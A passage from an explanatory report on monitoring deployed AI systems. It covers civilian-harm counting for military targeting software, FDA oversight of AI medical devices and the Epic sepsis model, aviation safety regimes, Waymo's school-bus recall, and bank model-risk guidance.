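Together, the lists contain 450 different incidents, so about 150 are missing from both. The true number is probably higher, because large incidents in cities are likely to appear on both lists and the military may learn of some from the outside group. Visiting a random sample of strikes, including those nobody complained about, would be a better check.

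Counts of civilian deaths also depend on which deaths they include. The Pentagon acknowledged that US operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, but the figure leaves out deaths from air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

The Pentagon has lost much of its capacity to do this work. In 2022 it launched the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which was meant to map where civilians were and analyse the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). In August 2026, Rose and Allam (*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*) reported that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep it and that the backlash might lead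 to a partial restoration. A month later, the United States sent no delegation when an international civilian-protection group it had helped to found met at NATO headquarters (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

In *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, Turse (2026) found that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Faster assessments could help families who are waiting for an answer, but the assistant needs monitoring too. If it relies on the same outdated imagery as the targeting staff, it may repeat their mistake and find no fault with the strike. The Pentagon could test the assistant on old cases that investigators settled by visiting the site, if it kept the records.

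As with the operational test office, fewer staff may find fewer problems, so the official number of deaths could fall while the real number rises.

### Separating the system from other causes

Suppose an army introduces targeting software and monthly civilian deaths rise from 10 to 60. Its records show where the strikes took place.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rural strikes | 80 | 240 |
| Deaths in rural strikes | 4 | 12 |
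| Urban strikes | 20 | 160 |
| Deaths in urban strikes | 6 | 48 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes overall | 10 | 15 |

Deaths per strike rose by half overall but did not change within either setting. In both months, rural strikes killed 5 people per 100 strikes and urban strikes killed 30. Four times as many strikes with the earlier mix of rural and urban strikes would have killed 40 people. The other 20 deaths are due to the larger share of urban strikes.

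The software may still have had an effect, because it may be the reason for the extra strikes. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and limited staff used to be one limit on how many targets armies attacked. Deaths per strike don't show the effect of additional strikes. An army should therefore report total harm, to show what happened to civilians, as well as harm per strike, to show how careful each attack was. Shereshevsky leaves open whether an army in a bitter urban war would have struck just as widely without the software.

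Evaluators need a comparison group to separate the effects of new software from those of looser rules introduced at the same time. Suppose commanders relax the rules everywhere in April, when one sector also receives the software, and a similar sector doesn't receive it until July. Before then, the second sector can serve as the comparison group because it has the looser rules but not the software.

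| Civilian deaths per 100 urban strikes | Before April | April to June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector with the software | 30 | 38 | +8 |
| Sector still waiting | 30 | 35 | +5 |

Deaths rose by 5 per 100 strikes in the sector still waiting for the software, which suggests that the new rules and other shared changes account for the same rise in the sector that received it. The software's estimated effect is the remaining 3 deaths per 100 strikes. This estimate is valid only if the death rate would have changed by the same amount in both sectors without the software, which is unlikely if the command gives new tools to the sector with the heaviest fighting. Choosing at random which sector receives the software first would make the comparison much fairer.

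Allam reports that the US administration ended the civilian harm programme in the same period as it lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. Officials told her the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. They may well be right, but a simple comparison of deaths before and after 2025 cannot separate the effects of these decisions from one another or from those of new software.

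Large samples are necessary because most strikes harm no civilians and a few kill many. Detecting a rise from 5 to 7.5 per cent in the share of strikes that harm a civilian takes about 1,470 strikes in each group, at the same false alarm rate and power as before. Each strike also needs a serious investigation and a record of whether the software contributed to it.

An army can measure some effects of targeting software without waiting for data from real strikes. It could give the same 500 target files to two teams, only one of which uses the software. Reviewers who do not know which team used it would then count the wrong targets and overlooked civilians in each team's recommendations. This would show whether the software changes recommendations, but not how many extra strikes a commander would order with it.

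### Who should act on the results

One view is that commanders are responsible and existing law is enough. An article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, notes that in the Israeli army only a military commander can make the final decision to use force, with or without AI. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the sequence of steps leading to a strike and AI that controls it. Holding commanders responsible keeps a named person answerable and guards against a danger that Dobos and colleagues describe, that soldiers who can blame a machine will take less care.

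A commander's judgment depends on the information he receives. Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* examines how bias, system error and speed can distort oversight. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* urges governments to ask how AI changes what commanders see and how quickly they act. Richard and colleagues add that an operator's presence is not evidence of oversight. Supporters of command responsibility should accept much of this, because a commander who knows that errors are rising is easier to hold responsible than one who was never told. But better information would not answer Shereshevsky's concern about a large number of individually lawful strikes.

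Others want independent review, since an army that counts its own mistakes has reasons to undercount them. The gap in Raqqa and the ease with which the Pentagon cut its own programme both support this view. Officers may object less than one might expect. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that international oversight increased their trust in AI for strategic decisions.

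Outside reviewers may misread classified evidence, leak it, or take so long that the model has been replaced before they report. Giving them security clearances and a fixed deadline could reduce these problems. They would also need the power to suspend a system, or at least to make a commander explain in writing why it is still in use.

The third position is that some uses should be barred, because monitoring records harm only after it has happened. The case is strongest for software that selects people to kill, where the harm is irreversible and it is often unknown whether the software chose correctly. Even a clean record proves little, because an army would need about 30,000 uses without a wrongful death to be 95 per cent confident that such deaths occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses.

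Supporters of targeting software can argue that human targeting also kills people before anyone counts the dead, so a ban could lead to more deaths if the software makes fewer mistakes. The software can also be tested on old files, or run silently beside human analysts, before it influences a strike. This is a good reason not to ban every targeting aid, but it is less persuasive where nobody can establish who was a fighter, because a silent trial then cannot show that the software makes fewer mistakes.

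Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest two options short of a ban. One would presume an AI-assisted strike unlawful if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. The other would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Both rules would apply before the attack. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define and that a threshold could encourage the defending side to place more of its fighters among civilians.

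## How medical devices and other regulated AI products are monitored

Hospitals also use AI whose mistakes can kill people, but unlike armies they answer to an outside regulator. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has authorised more than 1,600 medical devices with AI functions, according to the Taiwanese news report *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026). Most of them analyse medical images. The FDA built its system for monitoring devices after sale around hardware such as stents and hip implants, and that system fits software less well.

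### From clearance to recall

A company that makes software to mark possible bleeding in brain scans will usually apply for clearance to sell it by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. This often requires no clinical trial. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 cleared devices to a registered prospective trial. Three of the 1,357 had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. For most devices, any evidence that patients benefit has to come after they go on sale.

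Once the software is in use, the company must report deaths and serious injuries that the software may have contributed to, as well as any malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The normal deadline is 30 days, or five working days if the company has to act quickly to protect public health. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and individual doctors can report voluntarily. The reports go into MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), a database that anyone can search.

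If the software proves faulty, the company can recall it, either by taking it off the market or by correcting it, for example with a software update. Companies start most recalls themselves, although the FDA can order one. In 2025 there were over 1,100 recalls of medical devices of all kinds, and 145 were in the most serious class.

### Approving updates in advance

A company that significantly changes a cleared device normally needs a new clearance, which is awkward for software that its developers retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, a plan has three parts:

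1. A list of the changes the company intends to make.
2. A protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

The plan for the brain-scan software might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the new version still finds at least 92 per cent of bleeds in a locked set of test scans. The company could then release any version that passed this test without asking the regulator again, but it could not use the plan to add tumour detection.

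A change control plan covers changes the company makes, but a hospital can buy a different scanner without telling the company. The plan helps in that case only if somebody is also measuring performance.

Software built on another company's language model is a harder case, because the device maker may not control when that model changes. Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that a telemedicine lobby group wants change control plans for such products. The law firm Katten (2026) notes that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the device maker's own.

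### The FDA's steps since 2025

The FDA has no general requirement that companies track the accuracy of a cleared AI device. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 per cent of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) listed it among the documents the agency hoped to finish in the coming fiscal year.

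In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that tests on old data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asks which measures hospitals and companies use, what triggers a closer look, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. A programme office has to answer the same questions for a military detector, and the FDA asked them because it had no standard answers. The University of Maryland, announcing joint work with the agency, likewise said that no standardised tools or datasets exist for monitoring AI after deployment.

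A discussion paper on generative AI devices followed in August 2026. It contains 26 questions, some about monitoring and agents, and is not guidance either, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments.

The most concrete step is a contract with ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety. ECRI (2026) announced the award on 3 December. Hospitals that volunteer will supply 12 months of data on how AI devices perform, ECRI will test some devices in its laboratory, and a public website will display the results. Data from many sites could show that a device works well in one hospital and badly in another, which no single hospital can discover. But hospitals that volunteer probably monitor their software better than most. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that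 in November ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals.

### What the public records reveal

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found only 943 MAUDE reports for 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two product types accounted for 63 per cent of the reports, with 319 for a system that identifies microbes and 275 for a blood glucose monitor. The paper also states that fewer than five devices produced over 98 per cent of the reports, but this contradicts the paper's own table, in which the four largest product types together account for only 82 per cent.

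The number of reports about a device is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Many of the glucose monitor's reports describe mistakes by users, such as using an expired test strip, and its maker may be more diligent about reporting than others. A remote heart monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts. MAUDE does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reports.

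The reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, about two-thirds did not state whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32 per cent had no date, compared with 22 per cent for medical devices in general. The database records two deaths, and according to the reports, the device was not to blame for either.

The main problem is that drift is not a reportable event, and better forms would not change that. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80 per cent chance of a disease. If only 30 of them have it, the software is badly wrong, but no single prediction is a malfunction, because a patient with an 80 per cent chance of disease may still be healthy. Only someone who compares all 100 predictions with the outcomes can find the error. Similarly, any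 one wrong label on a farm truck in the imaginary aerial detector's second spring could have been bad luck.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers file a report every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use. These reports would reveal a change, such as a new scanner, only if the manufacturer knew about it.

Recalls are also rare. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices and found that 43, or 4.8 per cent, had been recalled by August 2024. Half of those recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation, a period in which a supplier might replace a language model several times.

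Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared neither in MAUDE nor in the safety notices the team collected from 18 European countries. The team matched records by name and may have missed some, but the public records seem to have contained no warning of about half the recalls. It is unclear how much warning they gave of the rest, because the team did not check whether the reports came before the recalls.

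The recall rate was 39 per cent among devices with a reported usage problem, such as use in a setting the maker had not intended, and under 4 per cent among the rest. After adjustment for other factors, the risk of recall was about 3.3 times as high for devices with a usage problem (95 per cent interval 0.97 to 10.7). The study puts more emphasis on missing clinical evidence, but the risk for devices lacking that evidence was only 1.4 times as high (interval 0.84 to 3.5), which is weak support for the study's main conclusion.

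*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that an earlier group of AI devices had lower rates of harm reports and recalls than devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, or their failures may be harder to notice. A small survey, described in AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*, gives some support to the second explanation. Of the 124 respondents, all responsible for quality, safety and compliance, nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9 per cent, or about 11 people, reported an error that reached a patient or affected care. ECRI now collects such cases, along with near misses, through a voluntary network.

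### The Epic sepsis model

Some of the most widely used hospital AI never went through FDA review. Epic's medical records software, which many American hospitals use, included a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals could switch it on without any independent published test.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, comparing its scores with the patients' records. The basic measure was how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but the study found 63 per cent.

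With the alert set at a score of 6, the results were:

| | Number of hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Sepsis occurred | 2,552 |
| Model raised an alert | 6,971 |
| Alert and sepsis | 843 |
| Sepsis but no alert | 1,709 |

The sepsis model missed two-thirds of the cases, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were right. The study covers one hospital system, and the figures depend on how the team defined the start of sepsis. Still, hundreds of hospitals had been using the model, and no regulator had required anyone to collect these figures.

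STAT News reported that in 2022 Epic overhauled the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. In 2024 the FDA reviewed and authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis.

A second Michigan study, by Kamran and colleagues (2024), found that the original model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when scores from the whole hospital stay were counted. The figure fell to 53 per cent when the study counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test for infection. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from signs in the data that doctors already suspected sepsis. Military software that ranks targets could look accurate for the same reason if its inputs show that a commander has already sent a drone to take a closer look. Testers should score such software only on the rankings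 it produced before anyone acted.

### An alarm that led a hospital to act

The University of Michigan Hospital had a clinical AI committee with the authority to switch models off. In April 2020 the committee deactivated alerts from the Epic sepsis model. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee, explained why in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Covid-19 had changed who was in hospital and altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model was raising spurious alerts.

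Another 2021 study measured the change at 24 American hospitals. Between the three weeks before the first Covid cases and the three weeks after, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent while daily sepsis alerts rose by 43 per cent. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

The Michigan committee's account gives no numerical limit for switching the model off, but a simple one would have worked. In a hospital with 500 patients, a rate of 9 per cent means that 45 patients have alerts on an average day. If one patient's alert were independent of another's, the number would seldom exceed 64 by chance. A rate of 21 per cent means 105 patients with alerts, so an alarm set at 64 would very probably have gone off on the first day at that rate. In practice the limit would have to be somewhat higher, because the same patients stay for several days.

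This monitor doesn't require confirmed diagnoses, but like any count of a model's outputs, it can't show why the number changed. A real wave of sepsis would also have increased the number of alerts, and switching the model off would then have been a mistake. The committee could tell the difference because its members knew about the pandemic.

Hospitals can copy the committee's authority more easily than its judgment. Schabacker tells hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management separates that authority into three decisions: overriding the tool for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. A squadron could divide these decisions among the analyst, the commander and the approving authority.

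### Europe's duties and their new dates

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written monitoring plan. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. This goes further than the American rules on reporting harm, because the provider cannot wait for complaints. However, the article sets no thresholds and says the effort should be proportionate to the risk.

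Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority where they happened. The deadline depends on the type of incident.

| Incident | Latest report after the provider becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a system wrongly denied people a benefit because of their ethnicity, its provider could have to report it even if nobody was hurt. The provider must also investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could hide the cause.

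These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope (2026), a leasing industry body, says the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products.

The start date for Articles 72 and 73 is slightly less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, while the two articles are in Chapter IX. But the articles bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the delayed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The sensible reading is that the monitoring duties start on the same later dates. Either way, there is no record yet of how well these duties work, and they will not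 cover systems used only by armed forces.

### What an army could copy

| Part of the civilian system | What it depends on | Could it work inside a classified system? |
|---|---|---|
| Updates approved in advance | A locked test set and a body that approves the plan | Yes, with little change |
| Pooled results from many sites | Comparable records and a trusted laboratory | Yes |
| Reports with deadlines | Somebody who notices the error | Yes, for errors that users can see |
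| Public database | Outside readers | Only in part |
| Recall | An authority independent of the seller and the user | Only if a government creates one |
| Complaints | People who know that software affected them | Hardly at all |

Change control plans fit military AI best, because nothing about them has to be public. A plan for the aerial detector could allow retraining for snow or a new camera. Each retrained version would have to find at least 88 of every 100 vehicles in a hidden test set, pass the tape tests, and fly with one squadron for two weeks before other squadrons received it. Relabelling a common farm truck as "military" would be outside the plan and need a full review. The plan would let routine repairs go out quickly and give the government the advance approval that the June 2026 memorandum requires for material modifications. Such plans are much less suitable when a supplier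 replaces a whole language model, because nobody can list in advance what will change.

Pooling reports would also work. An army's own logs can record how often each unit uses each version, so it could calculate failure rates, which the FDA can't get from MAUDE. The reporting rule would need to be broader, though, requiring units to report a fall in measured performance or a change in operating conditions as well as individual accidents.

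An internal database could still help one squadron learn that another had the same problem, but outsiders could not criticize it. Babic and colleagues could expose the blank fields in MAUDE because its records are public. Officials with a secret database could leave the same fields blank for years, and auditors with security clearances could replace only part of the outside criticism.

Recalls are harder to transfer to military AI. Companies recall medical devices voluntarily partly because injured patients can sue them. American law shields military suppliers from many such claims when the government approved the design, so the pressure to recall a system would have to come from the contract or from an official with the power to suspend its use. Suspension can also lead to more deaths in war than in medicine. A hospital that switches off a sepsis alert still has its nurses and doctors, while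 a unit under attack may have no substitute for the software that finds incoming drones. The official could therefore set a date by which each unit must stop using a faulty version, with exceptions for units that have no alternative.

Internal checks cannot fully replace complaints from people affected by a system's errors. Hospital staff who receive many false alerts have good reason to object, and a misdiagnosed patient often returns. A farmer whose truck a detector misclassifies as military has no similar opportunity to report the error. The best available substitute is to accept reports from residents, doctors and groups such as Airwars, and to require someone with access to the logs to check each report against the software's output by a fixed deadline.

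## How aviation, road transport, banking and nuclear weapons are monitored

Nobody can use public reports to calculate a medical AI device's failure rate, because the reports don't include how often the device was used. Investigators calculate the rate by dividing the number of failures by an exposure figure, such as the number of uses, flights or miles. Some older safety regimes collect exposure figures much better than medicine does. Safety regimes also differ in who must report, how quickly, and who can order everyone to stop using a faulty product.

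### Civil aviation

Airlines check flights for signs of danger even when nothing went wrong. In flight data monitoring, software reads an aircraft's recorder after each flight and counts events outside preset limits, such as an aircraft still flying too fast 1,000 feet above the runway. Nearly all these flights land safely, but if rushed approaches at one airport rise from 40 to 90 in every 10,000 landings, the airline can change its procedures before an aircraft runs off the end of the runway. International standards require such a programme for airlines that fly aeroplanes of more than 27 tonnes. In the United States it is voluntary, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the country's aviation regulator, generally agrees not to punish anyone on the basis of the data.

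American aviation has a confidential reporting system for what a flight recorder cannot capture, such as why a pilot misread a chart. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has run the system since 1976 and removes names before anyone else reads a report. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, provided there was no accident or crime. The system has collected about two million reports. They are useful for discovering problems but are a poor measure of how common those problems are, because nobody knows what share of events people report.

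Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident immediately, and a manufacturer has 24 hours to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) once it determines that certain dangerous defects have occurred. The NTSB investigates but does not regulate, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises an airline. The FAA can ground aircraft, which the NTSB cannot, and can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or restrict every aircraft of a type.

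A regulator with good information may still not use its power. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, after flight control software repeatedly pushed its nose down. Within ten days the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. In December its analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software was not fixed. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the type three days later, after most other countries had done so.

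In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation and took comments until February 2026. Under the proposal, a company seeking approval would define the conditions in which its system may operate and plan how to check that it stays safe in service. EASA planned a second proposal to adapt the guidance to particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic management. EASA's remit excludes military aircraft, but a defence ministry could adopt the finished guidance voluntarily.

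### How the US Air Force investigates its own crashes

After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally holds two investigations. A safety board tries to prevent future accidents. It can promise witnesses that the Air Force will not use their statements to discipline them, and its analysis stays confidential. A separate accident board gathers evidence for lawsuits and disciplinary action, and to inform the public. The accident board receives the safety board's factual material, such as recorder data and photographs, but has to interview witnesses itself.

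A mechanic who skipped an inspection can admit it to the Air Force's safety board without the admission being used to prosecute him. He can still be punished if the accident board finds out independently. The Supreme Court protected this arrangement in 1984, when it ruled that freedom of information law did not require the Air Force to release confidential statements from a crash inquiry.

Each service also publishes its rate of serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours. The Air Force's rate was about 44 in 1947 and has usually been below 2 in recent decades. Better engines and training account for much of that improvement, so investigations explain at most part of it. But the rate lets the service notice when one type of aircraft is doing worse than the rest.

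The US military is also willing to stop using equipment it needs. In November 2023 an Air Force Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed off Japan and killed all eight people aboard. A week later the services grounded their entire fleet of about 400. Flights resumed in March 2024 under new restrictions. According to the public accident report, the causes were a gearbox failure and the decision to keep flying after repeated warnings. The grounding happened in peacetime, though, and the services had other aircraft for most of the Osprey's jobs.

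### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In the United States, companies that make or operate automated vehicles report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The current rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and apply only to companies that NHTSA has named. These companies must report a crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

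| Type of crash involving a fully automated system | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days after the company learns of it |
| Probable property damage above $1,000, and some cheaper crashes | 15th of the following month |

The duty to report starts when a company receives an allegation, even from a news report, so the company cannot delay because it has not verified the facts. A late or false report can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

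Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that this rule forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. A short deadline is of little use if nobody reads the report when it arrives. Most companies called NHTSA immediately about notable crashes anyway. In January 2026, for instance, a car operated by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency that day and filed the required report five days later.

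The order's larger weakness is that it does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the published crash counts are therefore not adjusted for either. A company with ten crashes could have a lower crash rate than a company with five if its vehicles drove more than twice as far. Companies with good telemetry may also look worse because they learn of more crashes. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* reports that NHTSA has announced plans for a rule that would make the order permanent. The rule would be an obvious opportunity to require companies to report mileage.

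Another gap is that the order covers only physical impacts. A driverless car that passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody does not trigger a report.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA.

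The cars already had a feature that made them avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. It caused no known trouble of this kind until a new release changed a different part of the software, which predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of Waymo's driverless cars receive the new release |
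| 22 September | A car passes a bus with its stop arm out, the first case Waymo later links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a correction |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates every affected car |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes another school bus in Austin, Texas |
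| November 2026 | NHTSA starts examining whether the correction was adequate |

It is not entirely clear whether Waymo or the person with the video noticed first, because Waymo's filing does not give the date on which its field monitoring flagged the event of 22 September. Waymo credits that monitoring with finding the event and says its engineers were already analysing a rise in such events in October. But NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives "Media Reports" as the reason for opening the investigation. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* says the incident in those reports also happened on 22 September, in Atlanta, so it may be the same event.

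The counts of violations also differ. Waymo's filing lists 12 traffic citations that it linked to the fault. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and that schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Police don't issue a citation for every violation, and some violations may have had causes other than the fault. At least one of Austin's buses carries cameras that film cars passing its stop arms, so the district did not have to rely on Waymo's records.

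The update programmed the cars to stay stopped for a school bus even if they seemed to be in its way. Five of the first 19 violations recorded in Austin came after Waymo wrote to the school district about the update on 5 November, though some of those cars may not yet have received it. The total had reached 24 by mid-January (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*), with 14 violations before the letter and 10 in the ten weeks after it.

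Whether the update helped depends on how many stopped buses the cars met. Suppose they met 2,000 before the letter, which would mean they passed 0.7 per cent of them illegally. The rate would then have fallen to 0.2 per cent if they met 5,000 afterwards, but risen to 1 per cent if they met only 1,000. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) quotes a Waymo spokesperson's belief that the updated cars did better than human drivers. That could be true, but checking it requires the number of stopped buses the cars met, which neither Waymo's filing nor the district's count includes.

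The January incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. The car then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. A monitor that scored only the software's perception might have recorded a success, since the car stopped and sent the right query. An army that puts a person in the loop also needs to measure that person's answers.

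NHTSA opened the second investigation because most of the incidents it identified in the first happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The second investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and has reached no conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. If so, later changes may have worked, or police and schools may have caught fewer cases.

Austin's school district repeatedly asked Waymo to suspend its cars during school travel hours. Community Impact reports that Waymo refused, and the district had no power to compel it. NHTSA can order a recall, but normally only after an investigation. California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted faster in November 2026, when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three cars had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic, according to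 The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo issued two recalls days later (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

Some recalls begin with a restriction on use because no repair exists yet. NHTSA (2026) records that Waymo's cars could drive into standing water, so the company limited their operation in bad weather and updated their maps while it worked on the software. NHTSA also records that Waymo similarly restricted freeway driving in a recall over closed construction zones. A commander who forbids the use of an aerial detector over snow is imposing a similar restriction.

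International rules on automated driving are moving towards continuous monitoring. Two new UN texts rely more on a company's safety management, its written safety case and reports from service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. UN News (2026) says manufacturers must continuously monitor and report performance so that others can assess the vehicles after deployment. Draft Regulation 185, the version that would bind participating countries, is still pending. United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it becomes final after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object. The United States is not a party to the underlying agreement, but it supported the parallel global text and planned to put it out for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

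### Banking

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, detect fraud and estimate losses. SR 11-7, a 2011 document from the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, was the main American guide to controlling these models for fifteen years. It asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people who did not build a model validate it, compare each model's forecasts with what happened, and limit a model's use where it was weak.

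On 17 April 2026 three agencies rescinded SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk management for banks, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, replaced it. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. One of the agencies states that the guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards" and that supervisors will not criticize banks for ignoring it, according to regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Regulators can still act against unsafe banking under their general powers.

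Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes that the replacement guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI. The Pentagon's testing manual excludes generative AI too. Any argument for applying bank practice to military language models should therefore rest on the merits of the old methods, because current US guidance does not apply them to such systems.

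One of the best of these methods is a test for models of trading losses, which the Basel Committee, a body that sets standards for bank regulators, added to international rules on bank capital in 1996. Each day the model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. The bank then counts how often its losses exceeded the forecast over 250 trading days.

| Days on which losses exceeded the forecast | Normal consequence |
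|---|---|
| 0–4 | None |
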